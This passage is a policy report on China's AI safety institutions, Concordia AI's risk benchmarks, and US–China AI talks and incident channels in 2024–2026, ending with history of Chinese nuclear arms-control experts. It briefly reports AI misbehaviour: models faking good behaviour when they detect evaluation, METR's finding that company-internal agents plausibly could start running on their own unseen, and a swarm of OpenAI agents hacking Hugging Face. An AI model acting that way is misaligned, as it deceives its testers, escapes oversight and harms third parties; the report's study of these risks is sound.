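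The platform mostly uses benchmarks that other researchers have published. Some measure capability, which is what a model could contribute to harm. Others measure safety, such as how often the model refuses a harmful request. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary of its first report, gives these results for the third quarter of 2025:

| Risk area | Benchmark | What it measures | Result |
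|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for attacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| Cyber offence | CyberSecEval2 | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year |
| Cyber offence | CyBench | Hacking exercises | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 in a year |
| Biological | BioLP-Bench | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Four models beat human experts |
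| Biological | SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% |
| Chemical | SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful requests | 30% of models refused more than 80% |
| General misuse | StrongReject | Resisting 31 methods of getting around safeguards | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| Loss of control | MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50 |

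For each risk area, the platform gives a model a capability score and a safety score and combines them into a risk index. The index is higher for more capable models and lower for safer ones. A very capable model can therefore have a low index if it reliably refuses to help with harm, and so can a weak model that refuses nothing.

The index can rise even when developers improve their safeguards. As a simplified example, suppose a model scores 55.4 at exploiting software flaws and refuses half of all harmful requests. Multiplying its score by the share of requests it doesn't refuse gives a risk of 27.7. A year later, its successor scores 91.7 and still refuses half, so the risk is about 45.9. To bring the risk back down to 27.7, the developer would have to raise the refusal rate to about 70%. Concordia AI combines several benchmarks and may not use this exact formula, but any index of this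 kind will behave similarly.

In the first report, for example, reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. They also made up most of what Concordia AI calls the Risk Pareto Frontier, the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe.

### What the monitor has found

In the first report, the highest risk index on record had risen over the previous year in all four areas, by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. These figures track only the riskiest model so far, so a single careless release can raise them, and they cannot fall even if other developers improve.

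Risk trends varied by developer. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk throughout. Cyber, biological and chemical risks spiked early in models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen, then fell, so Chinese developers evidently can improve their safeguards. Loss-of-control risk rose most sharply in Grok, an American model, and biological risk rose steeply in Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent.

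Concordia AI's main finding for the first quarter of 2026 was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse a dangerous request and can easily check whether it does. Honesty is harder to train, because a model may learn only to appear honest to its testers. Tong and colleagues found a similar split using a different set of tests, ForesightSafety Bench.

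Concordia AI launched the second version of the platform on 19 July 2026 and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold, far more than the 17–50% increases in the first report, with several models crossing a key threshold. Models became much more capable in 2026, so a large increase is plausible. It also doesn't contradict the finding about better safeguards, since capability may have grown faster than safeguards improved. But the increase coincided with the new version, so harder tests or a different scale could account for part of it. The best way to check would be to score the same older models with both versions.

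Concordia AI also set the threshold itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies set theirs differently, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed one. A foreign government shouldn't assume that a model over Concordia AI's threshold would also be over OpenAI's, or in the red zone of the framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai laboratory.

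### What public benchmarks can show

Public benchmarks are good at showing which models have weak safeguards and how quickly abilities are growing. They are cheap enough to run on dozens of models, and anyone can repeat them. Concordia AI's broad findings also agree with other people's. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at solving problems in laboratory work, and that in 2025 they began to complete cyber tasks that usually require ten years of experience. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American research group, ranks the safeguards in much the same order as Concordia AI, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's the hardest to break and the Chinese models' the easiest.

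The scores are a poorer guide to how much harm a model would do, and the Shanghai laboratory's biology tests have the same weakness. Public questions can also end up in a model's training data, which would raise its score without making it more capable. Gray Swan, an American testing company, keeps its questions private for this reason, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

A good safety score can be misleading. Gray Swan found in November 2026 that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance of succeeding. If each attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, Google might block the user after a few attempts, but a test of the model alone doesn't measure that protection, and open-weight models lack it.

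Loss of control is the hardest area to cover. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which Chinese researchers have studied as "evaluation faking". Benchmarks of released models also can't show what companies do with their strongest models before release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR also received private information about how the companies use these models, and concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without anyone knowing. Concordia AI does not appear to have similar access in China, so its platform could miss the same danger in a Chinese company.

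### The problem of relying on one source

Concordia AI's work often reaches foreign readers through other outlets. The news article about China's growing output of safety papers and the American podcast both used Concordia AI's count. Jason Zhou, one of its senior managers, has also published with Stanford's translation project, according to DigiChina's profile of Zhou. A co-author of Concordia AI's 2026 report helped compile a reading list on Chinese AI governance with Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, and Zhou commented on a draft of the list. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and nobody has hidden it, but the same claim in a newsletter, a podcast and a news article may come from a single source.

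Concordia AI promotes cooperation on AI safety, so it also benefits when foreigners believe that Chinese experts take the risks seriously. It might choose encouraging examples or count borderline papers as frontier safety research, though it is less likely to invent evidence. Its record is fairly reassuring. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, even though this did not help its cause. Readers can compare its summary with Ding's translated takeaways in *ChinAI #343*.

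Independent sources confirm that Chinese concern about AI safety is real. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Other sources are less flattering, particularly about what companies disclose. The podcast counted five of ten companies as publishing safety evaluations. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It could match published safety test results to only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Both counts can be right, because a company that has published one evaluation may have released dozens of models without any. Companies may also test in private, and many of the 857 models were probably too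 weak to be dangerous.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades eight developers, found that Z.AI had begun to share more about how it assesses risk, though reviewers still thought that companies' disclosures left out important risks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company it graded, Western or Chinese, a score above C- for its plans to prevent an existential disaster.

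Concordia AI concentrates on frontier risks, so someone who reads only its reports could easily forget how much official safety work is about politics. Critics of Chinese censorship focus on that political work in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) and Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026). *Red Lines* (2026), by American security analysts, treats China's advanced AI systems as a growing threat to the United States and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models.

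News of some events hardly reaches foreigners. In July 2026, Tsinghua opened a hub for AI safety research. Speakers at the opening named similar centres in Berkeley and London as models to follow. The podcast's host attended but could find no coverage in English. Newer publications such as the China AI Bulletin, which works directly from Chinese filings, standards and company releases, may help fill this gap, but they will be most useful if they find things that Concordia AI has missed.

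### What it can do, and what it could lose

Concordia AI can do several things that would be awkward for an official institute. It compares Chinese and American models by name, while CAICT usually leaves the names out. It can call a company's safety promises vague, whereas an official institute might be criticising a member of its own alliance. It can also discuss a slowdown with OpenAI staff without committing the Chinese government to anything. Foreigners might take the same conversation with a ministry institute as an official signal.

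Concordia AI is also unusual in China. As the podcast's host observed, the country has nothing like the American network of AI safety non-profits, where a few people with an unpopular idea can persuade a rich donor to support them for years. Chinese universities do much of the AI safety research instead. They could continue it without Concordia AI, but professors have less reason to write newsletters in English or update a ranking every quarter.

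If officials stopped tolerating Concordia AI, it would probably lose its forum in Shanghai, its place in the working group on safety standards and much of its contact with companies. It might be able to keep running the monitoring platform from Singapore, since the platform tests models that are already available. Its reports would suffer more, because they depend on people in China being willing to talk to it. So far officials have shown little sign of displeasure, and Concordia AI publishes its rankings in both Chinese and English.

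Foreign distrust may be the more immediate worry. The podcast's host, though sympathetic, conceded in an earlier interview with Tse, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, that friendly conversations can't rule out a hidden agenda on the Chinese side. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared the spread of Chinese AI models in America to that of Huawei telecoms equipment, which American taxpayers later paid to remove. The committee was investigating models, not meetings between experts, but a company under such pressure could decide that a visit from a Beijing organisation wasn't worth the trouble.

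Concordia AI would be less useful to its foreign contacts if it lost the trust of Chinese institutions, and vice versa. OpenAI's staff wanted to hear from people who know what Chinese scientists and companies think, and Chinese institutions that work with Concordia AI gain a route to foreign experts. Tse therefore has to be careful even in ordinary remarks. At the 2026 conference he told Sixth Tone, for its article *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up*, that China was "positioning itself as an architect of multilateral AI governance". Officials in Beijing would be happy with that description, but a suspicious reader in Washington could take it as a warning about China or as promotion of China.

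## How do these experts meet foreign counterparts, and what stands in the way?

Chinese AI safety specialists meet their foreign counterparts through visits, such as Concordia AI's to OpenAI, and at track 2 talks and summits. They also sign joint statements and contribute to an international scientific report. The Chinese and American governments resumed talks about AI in 2026, but the published accounts don't mention anyone from the institutions that do the safety work.

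### Scientists' statements and the joint assessment

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua convenes the dialogues with the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu. The first four meetings each ended with a statement.

| Meeting | Main proposals |
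|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Governments should register the most capable models, and developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI should not copy or improve itself without approval, seek power, help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its developers |
| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare together for AI emergencies and pay for research on how to verify safety claims |
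| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should give assurances of safety before release, and countries should agree on red lines that others can check |

The Beijing list gave both sides a common vocabulary. But the scientists sign as individuals, so a professor can accept a red line without committing a laboratory or ministry to anything. The proposal on research budgets would have cost companies the most money, and leading developers, Chinese or Western, have shown little sign of adopting it.

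The International AI Safety Report has a more official basis, since governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Bengio chairs it, independent experts write it, and a panel nominated by about 30 governments and several international bodies comments on the drafts. For the first full edition, in January 2025, Zeng Yi was China's panel member, Yao and Zhang were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. The report sets out evidence and leaves policy to governments, which makes it easier for a Chinese nominee to take part.

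The report has also reached people in China who don't work on AI safety. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign analysts link to the Ministry of State Security, cited it in an essay on relations with the United States. The essay warned that losing control of AI could cause trouble in areas from nuclear weapons to finance, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). A foreign policy institute may find a report like this easier to cite than an appeal signed by worried scientists.

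### What track 2 talks have produced

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua have discussed AI and national security since 2019, in the longest-running track 2 channel on the subject. R. David Edelman, an American participant, drew on seven years of these talks in *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast recorded alongside a UN conference. The podcast covered AI-enabled cyber and biological risks and the prospects for talks between governments.

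The channel has produced a shared glossary of AI terms, which can help negotiators avoid misunderstandings over words such as anquan. The talks also continued through years when the governments had no regular AI channel of their own, so the participants already knew one another when official interest returned.

Two scholars at Fu's centre published detailed proposals just before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and instead proposed technical exchanges on evaluating AI, joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, work on common terms, and a way to communicate about incidents. Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the two countries' existing understanding about nuclear weapons by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out in more detail how to assess and control the risks.

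By November, two of Xiao's four ideas, incident communication and exchanges on testing, were on the official agenda. It's hard to credit the Tsinghua centre with this. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Washington proposed the alert system, and American experts had been suggesting similar things. Before the summit, other Chinese experts had also called for official talks, including Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences at Davos in January and Fu, who urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in Munich in February. But the American government changed its mind only after April, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI had become at hacking.

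### Summits and the network that left China out

China has attended the main AI summits since Bletchley but has not signed every statement. It signed the Bletchley declaration and took part in the Seoul summit of May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement there. The Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.AI) did sign a set of safety commitments at Seoul, alongside the leading American companies. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, which focused much less on severe risks, while the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

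The international network of AI safety institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit left out China, which mattered most for testing. In several joint exercises, including one on AI agents in 2025, the network's members gave the same models the same tasks and compared their results. They learned where their methods disagreed, for example when a model behaved differently in another language. Chinese testers did not get this practice, which Zhou Bowen's idea of mutual recognition would depend on.

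CnAISDA gave foreign institutes a Chinese body to invite, but a closed-door evening meeting in Shanghai doesn't replace a joint test. A single foreign institute could still run a joint test with the Shanghai laboratory if its own government agreed.

### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

The first talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American team, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese team. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the American technical experts wanted to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese diplomats wanted the United States to lift export controls.

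Chris McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese diplomats "complained" about controls on AI chips during talks with the United States. He led policy on China and AI at Joe Biden's National Security Council, so he knew the American side of the talks well. His account leaves out the four Chinese agencies with a stake in AI that also sent officials.

Julian Gewirtz, who was the council's senior director for China, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Chinese government at first showed little interest in talking to the Americans, partly because it was unhappy about export controls. He says it later decided that the world expected the two powers to show leadership and that talking carried little risk.

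In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China treats this as a result of the Geneva dialogue. The leaders and their senior advisers had also discussed AI directly, so Geneva may have contributed less than the timing suggests. Neither side has a way to verify the understanding, and neither seems to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine. Still, it was the first limit on AI that the two governments jointly accepted. They did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

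### The agreements of 2026

Donald Trump's officials at first had no interest in AI safety talks, and Gewirtz recalls that some openly mocked the idea. He thinks Mythos changed their minds because the danger was no longer just a prediction. When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two presidents agreed to set up an official AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. China's announcement gave no agenda, though its ambassador in Washington had urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

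Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) could still report few details. The first session took place in New York on 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington.

During that visit, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. AI was seventh on the Chinese list of eight points of consensus, which Xinhua published. Xinhua also reported that the two militaries would soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

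The governments published separate texts, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House also says the next exchange will happen "by" November, and the Chinese text says "in" November. These differences are small, but according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name, and if so, Beijing ignored that part of the deal within a day.

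Bessent gave a speech in New York on 10 November about the existing US-China AI dialogue. The next day, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, made it sound new. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

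After that meeting, on 19 November, Bessent said that the presidents had also agreed on military AI. He said in one statement that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and in another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for joint work against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement.

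It is also unclear whether officials held a separate AI session in November. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), written for the Chinese business magazine Caixin on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next round as due that month. The governments may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

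### Who took part

| Talks | American side | Chinese side | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | White House and State Department, with technical experts | Foreign ministry, with four other agencies | None announced |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden | Xi | Human control over nuclear use |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump | Xi | Agreement to hold a dialogue |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer | Vice-Premier He Lifeng | First session of the new dialogue |
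| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump | Xi, with Cai Qi, Wang Yi and He Lifeng | Incident channel and a November round |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump | Xi | Military understanding, according to Bessent |

Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names only He, Bessent and Greer at the New York talks. It has one sentence on AI, after several on trade. For the White House meeting on 24 September, Xinhua lists Cai, Wang, He "and others". Neither account mentions CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory, Tsinghua, CnAISDA or Concordia AI.

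News agencies usually name only the most senior people, so a specialist from one of these bodies could have been present or written the briefing papers. Two of the Chinese officials also have links to the field. Cai chairs the Party commission above the CAC, and He used to run the NDRC, the planning commission that reportedly oversees CnAISDA. These links make expert advice possible, but the published record contains no evidence that the institutions took part.

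The American team changed as much as the Chinese one. Washington sent people who understood the technology in 2024 and tariff negotiators in 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that the New York session took place under the economic and trade consultation mechanism and that follow-up would use the same mechanism.

He and Bessent can get a decision from their presidents, which Yang Tao could not offer his counterparts in Geneva. But the choice also puts AI safety and chips in the same negotiation. Singer and McGuire disagree about much else, but both reject trading access to advanced chips for Chinese safety promises. A negotiator who handles both subjects will find that trade harder to avoid.

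Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives a rare hint of how official and track 2 talks might connect. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations told its author that time had been very short in September, so the detailed work would come in November. The author also spoke to a core participant in track 2 talks. The commentary suggested that the November talks start with what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. The Shanghai laboratory and TC260 have spent years on these questions, so it would be odd to settle them without consulting their specialists.

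### How an incident channel might work

The incident channel is the most practical result of the 2026 talks, but neither government has explained how it will work. Berkowitz points out that nobody has defined which incidents would qualify, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

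An incident in July 2026 helps show what is missing. A swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. If a similar swarm broke into a Chinese hospital, technicians would see an attack from American servers and might reasonably suspect an American intelligence agency. OpenAI would first have to notice what its agents had done, then tell the US government, which would have to decide quickly whether to admit it to Beijing. Someone in Beijing would need to answer, pass the message to people who could check the technical details, and persuade senior officials that it was true.

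Most of this chain lies within the two countries rather than in the channel itself. Companies would need a duty to report, but Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan left out private companies. China's national computer emergency centre would be a natural place to check an alert, but neither government has announced a role for it.

Sun Chenghao sees the channel as a good first step because it requires only shared vulnerabilities, not trust. He wants named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. But such lines have a poor record. When American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in the title of *Before the first AI crisis* that the two capitals "need a habit of talking". That habit may matter more than the equipment,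 because an official who has already discussed minor incidents with a counterpart is more likely to pick up the phone for a serious one.

Regular use would also give each government evidence of the other's intentions. If Beijing reported an accident involving a Chinese model before foreigners discovered it, that would be better evidence than another statement about human control. Washington could do the same by reporting an accident involving an American model.

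### American barriers

The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that Washington considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Americans need a licence, which they seldom get, to send these organisations products, software or technical information that the export rules cover. The department added Zhipu in January 2025 and BAAI in March 2025.

The export rules don't cover published research, so an American scientist can attend BAAI's conference and discuss a published paper there. Sending BAAI an unpublished test of hacking ability would be much riskier. A specialist in export law can tell these cases apart, but a university or company without one may avoid the meeting altogether. The listings also affect organizations that foreigners have good reason to talk to, as BAAI's dialogue and Z.AI's early safety testing show.

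Some politicians want wider limits. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a measure that would have denied federal research money to scientists who had recently worked with certain Chinese institutions, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill that December. A proposal like this can discourage cooperation even if it fails, because a young researcher can't know whether a later Congress will pass it and penalise work done several years earlier. The American and Chinese governments renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, but it covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies.

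Officials worry more about the content of safety talks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains in the ChinaTalk discussion that learning how to test a model for an ability may indirectly help someone build it. For example, a good test of hacking skill contains realistic exercises and a way to score them automatically. A developer can use these to train a model, by running it through the exercises thousands of times and rewarding each success.

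For now, the two sides can choose their subjects carefully. Singer would let them discuss how to organise red teams, but not the prompts that extract sensitive data or the specialist biology that testers feed into models. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Sheehan suggested discussing loss-of-control tests, models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and better sandboxes. Knowing how to contain a model in a sandbox does little to help anyone attack a foreign network. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed beginning with incidents that are already public.

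American officials also have a selfish reason to share some of what they know about testing, because a dangerous Chinese model could harm Americans too. Sheehan judges that leading Chinese companies test for frontier risks far less thoroughly than American ones, partly because complying with Chinese rules takes up so much of their effort. The Shanghai laboratory is a more equal partner than these companies. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the laboratory's results on extreme risks similar to Anthropic's.

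Accusations of theft make these exchanges harder to defend in Washington. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their answers, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the claim groundless. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened controls on advanced chips.

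### Chinese barriers

Some obstacles on the Chinese side directly affect safety work. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report newly found flaws in their network products to MIIT within two days. The rules also bar anyone from sharing details of undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. They were written for ordinary software, but AI models now find such flaws in large numbers. If a Chinese laboratory discovered one while testing a model, it probably could not share the full results with the British institute until the flaw was public.

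Travel is another problem. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or face arrest. Some people still go, including Concordia AI's team, which visited San Francisco in October 2026. But it is less risky to send policy experts than engineers who know how a company's best model works, and technical talks need some of those engineers. Meeting in Singapore or Geneva avoids part of the problem.

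Beijing is also wary of joining anything another country designed. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanges on incident reports, testing methods and red-teaming. But she wrote in May that China wouldn't accept "being folded passively" into rules for risk assessment or technology review that the United States set alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. When the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries in November, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive "small circles", according to China News Service.

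These complaints serve Chinese commercial interests, as American controls serve American ones. But the network of safety institutes did start without China, so an expert in Beijing who argues for adopting its test methods has to explain why China should follow standards it did not help write. Official approval makes engagement easier. Chan thinks the leadership's "green light" for the new dialogue matters a great deal, even if the first sessions achieve little, because Chinese institutions can take part without guessing whether Beijing approves.

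### Will Beijing bargain in good faith?

McGuire argued before the May summit that it won't. In his view, the Chinese government fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears terrorists with dangerous models, and treats safety talks as a way to get technology. He sees Geneva as evidence. He adds that China has long distrusted arms control, has a poor record of keeping its commitments, and never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which pushed Washington and Moscow into their first agreements within nine months. He considers the nuclear understanding of 2024 a special case because neither country would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field.

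He therefore recommends a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure". He estimates that stricter export controls could widen the American lead from eight months to as much as two years, and he argues that China would have a reason to accept limits on both countries if it feared American AI.

Some of McGuire's evidence is open to dispute. He writes that Beijing had long sought a safety dialogue, but Gewirtz, who worked in the same White House, remembers the Americans pushing for it. Sheehan thought in May 2026 that they were pushing again. If Beijing had seen the talks as a promising way to get chips, it should have been keener. Gewirtz also says that Beijing has kept its own laboratories from buying some of the Nvidia chips they want, and Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the chips it could legally buy. China may still want the best chips while avoiding dependence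 on the second-best, but access to American hardware can't be its only aim.

The plan for maximum pressure also depends on verification. McGuire writes that any agreement would be impossible to verify today, but he expects China to comply later for fear that superior American models would detect cheating. Nobody has shown that a better model can reveal what another country is training in a closed data centre. His timetable also looks less plausible because the American lead has shrunk. China Daily reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found the gap in benchmark scores between the best Chinese and American models fell from about 15% early in 2026 to 3% in October. McGuire could reply that Washington had left open the loopholes he wanted to close.

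The sceptics have a stronger case when they look at what China has agreed to: a dialogue, a telephone line and a principle about human control, none of which would delay any Chinese model. The United States has accepted no more than China has, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make America lose its lead. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doesn't think arms control is a suitable approach at this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such a negotiation. He would start with standards and guidelines.

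Singer reads the same history more hopefully. He thinks the first talks failed because the two sides came to discuss different things. He also thinks China has since invested more in safety, so a narrow conversation about extreme risks is now possible. His argument applies more to China's experts than to its leaders. The Shanghai laboratory's tests make a technical meeting worth holding, but an American negotiator can't learn from them what He Lifeng would accept.

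Several former US officials support talks for reasons that don't depend on good faith. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control officer at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in San Francisco in July that dialogue was a matter of "self-preservation". Dialogue shows Americans where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed, Chow reports, and without it they would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is probably the easiest argument to make in Washington, because it holds even if McGuire is right about Beijing's motives. But it also gives Chinese security officials a good reason to keep their best specialists at home.

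## How did China's nuclear arms control experts gain influence?

McGuire is right that China has a long history of distrusting arms control, and its nuclear scientists once shared that distrust. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Premier Zhou Enlai asked Zhu Guangya, the physicist who organised China's bomb project, to report on the agreement, and Zhu called it "a big scam". He argued that the superpowers had already done nearly all the tests they needed and could do the rest underground, while China had yet to test its first bomb. Twenty-five years later, Zhu arranged China's first formal arms control talks with American scientists. Wang (2019) pieces this story together in *Controlled Exchanges* from diaries and Chinese memoirs.

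China had few arms control specialists when it joined the Geneva disarmament conference in 1980. The conference is the main forum where governments negotiate arms control treaties, and many of its disputes are technical, such as how to tell a small nuclear explosion from an earthquake. Chinese diplomats needed advice from people who understood nuclear weapons, most of whom worked in the weapons programme.

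### How bomb designers took up arms control

The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) develops China's nuclear weapons, mainly at Mianyang in Sichuan province. Its Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM) in Beijing models warheads on computers and also studies arms control. Arms control specialists were always a small minority at CAEP. In 2004, Hu Side, a senior CAEP scientist, said that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear materials and related subjects, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997.

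The scientists first took up arms control to protect their own work. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping ended Chinese tests in the atmosphere under foreign pressure, overruling the leaders of the weapons programme. Zhu and his colleagues saw that international politics could suddenly change what they were allowed to do. They expected the United States, which had little left to learn from testing, to push for a ban on all tests. They therefore persuaded the government to speed up underground testing while it still could, and began to study arms control so that the next change wouldn't surprise them.

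The American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky gave Chinese experts a way to learn about arms control. He had advised China on building a particle accelerator and chaired the arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. In May 1988 he met about 30 Chinese scientists and defence analysts in Beijing, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. One pointed out that a Chinese group paid by the government would not be speaking as independent scientists. Panofsky acknowledged that the two sides were in different positions but said informal talks would still be useful. He openly criticised American nuclear doctrine, while none of the Chinese participants directly questioned Chinese policy.

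Zhu stayed away from the sessions but controlled them closely. He had to get clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. When a smaller Chinese team held two days of talks with the Americans that October, its members reported to him every night, and he suggested questions to ask and opinions to express. At the closing banquet, Panofsky briefly reported on the talks to Zhu, who showed no interest in the details, presumably because he already knew them.

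In 1991 these meetings led to a permanent body, the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, with Zhu as chairman. The defence science commission, which oversaw weapons research, sponsored the group at first, and a nominally non-governmental peace association took over later. The group's members were all state employees. Zhu also established arms control physics as a new branch of applied physics, with its own students. Du Xiangwan, a CAEP scientist and later a leader of the group, edited a textbook on the subject. The dialogue with the Americans has outlasted all of its founders' terms in office, and the National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* still lists it as in progress. In 2008 the two sides published a glossary of nuclear terms, as Brookings and Tsinghua later did for AI.

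Zhu declined to seek money from foreign foundations for Chinese arms control research, but some of his younger colleagues studied abroad with American funding. Ford, Carnegie, MacArthur and Ploughshares paid for a small group from the laboratories to train in the 1990s, and its members later rose through the bureaucracy, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Arms Control in China Today*. Li Bin, who ran IAPCM's arms control division, held a fellowship at MIT and Princeton and joined China's test ban delegation in 1996, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Zou Yunhua, Zhu's assistant, was a senior colonel who spent time at Panofsky's laboratory at Stanford. She negotiated on how to detect secret tests, according to her biography in Zou (1999), in *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests*.

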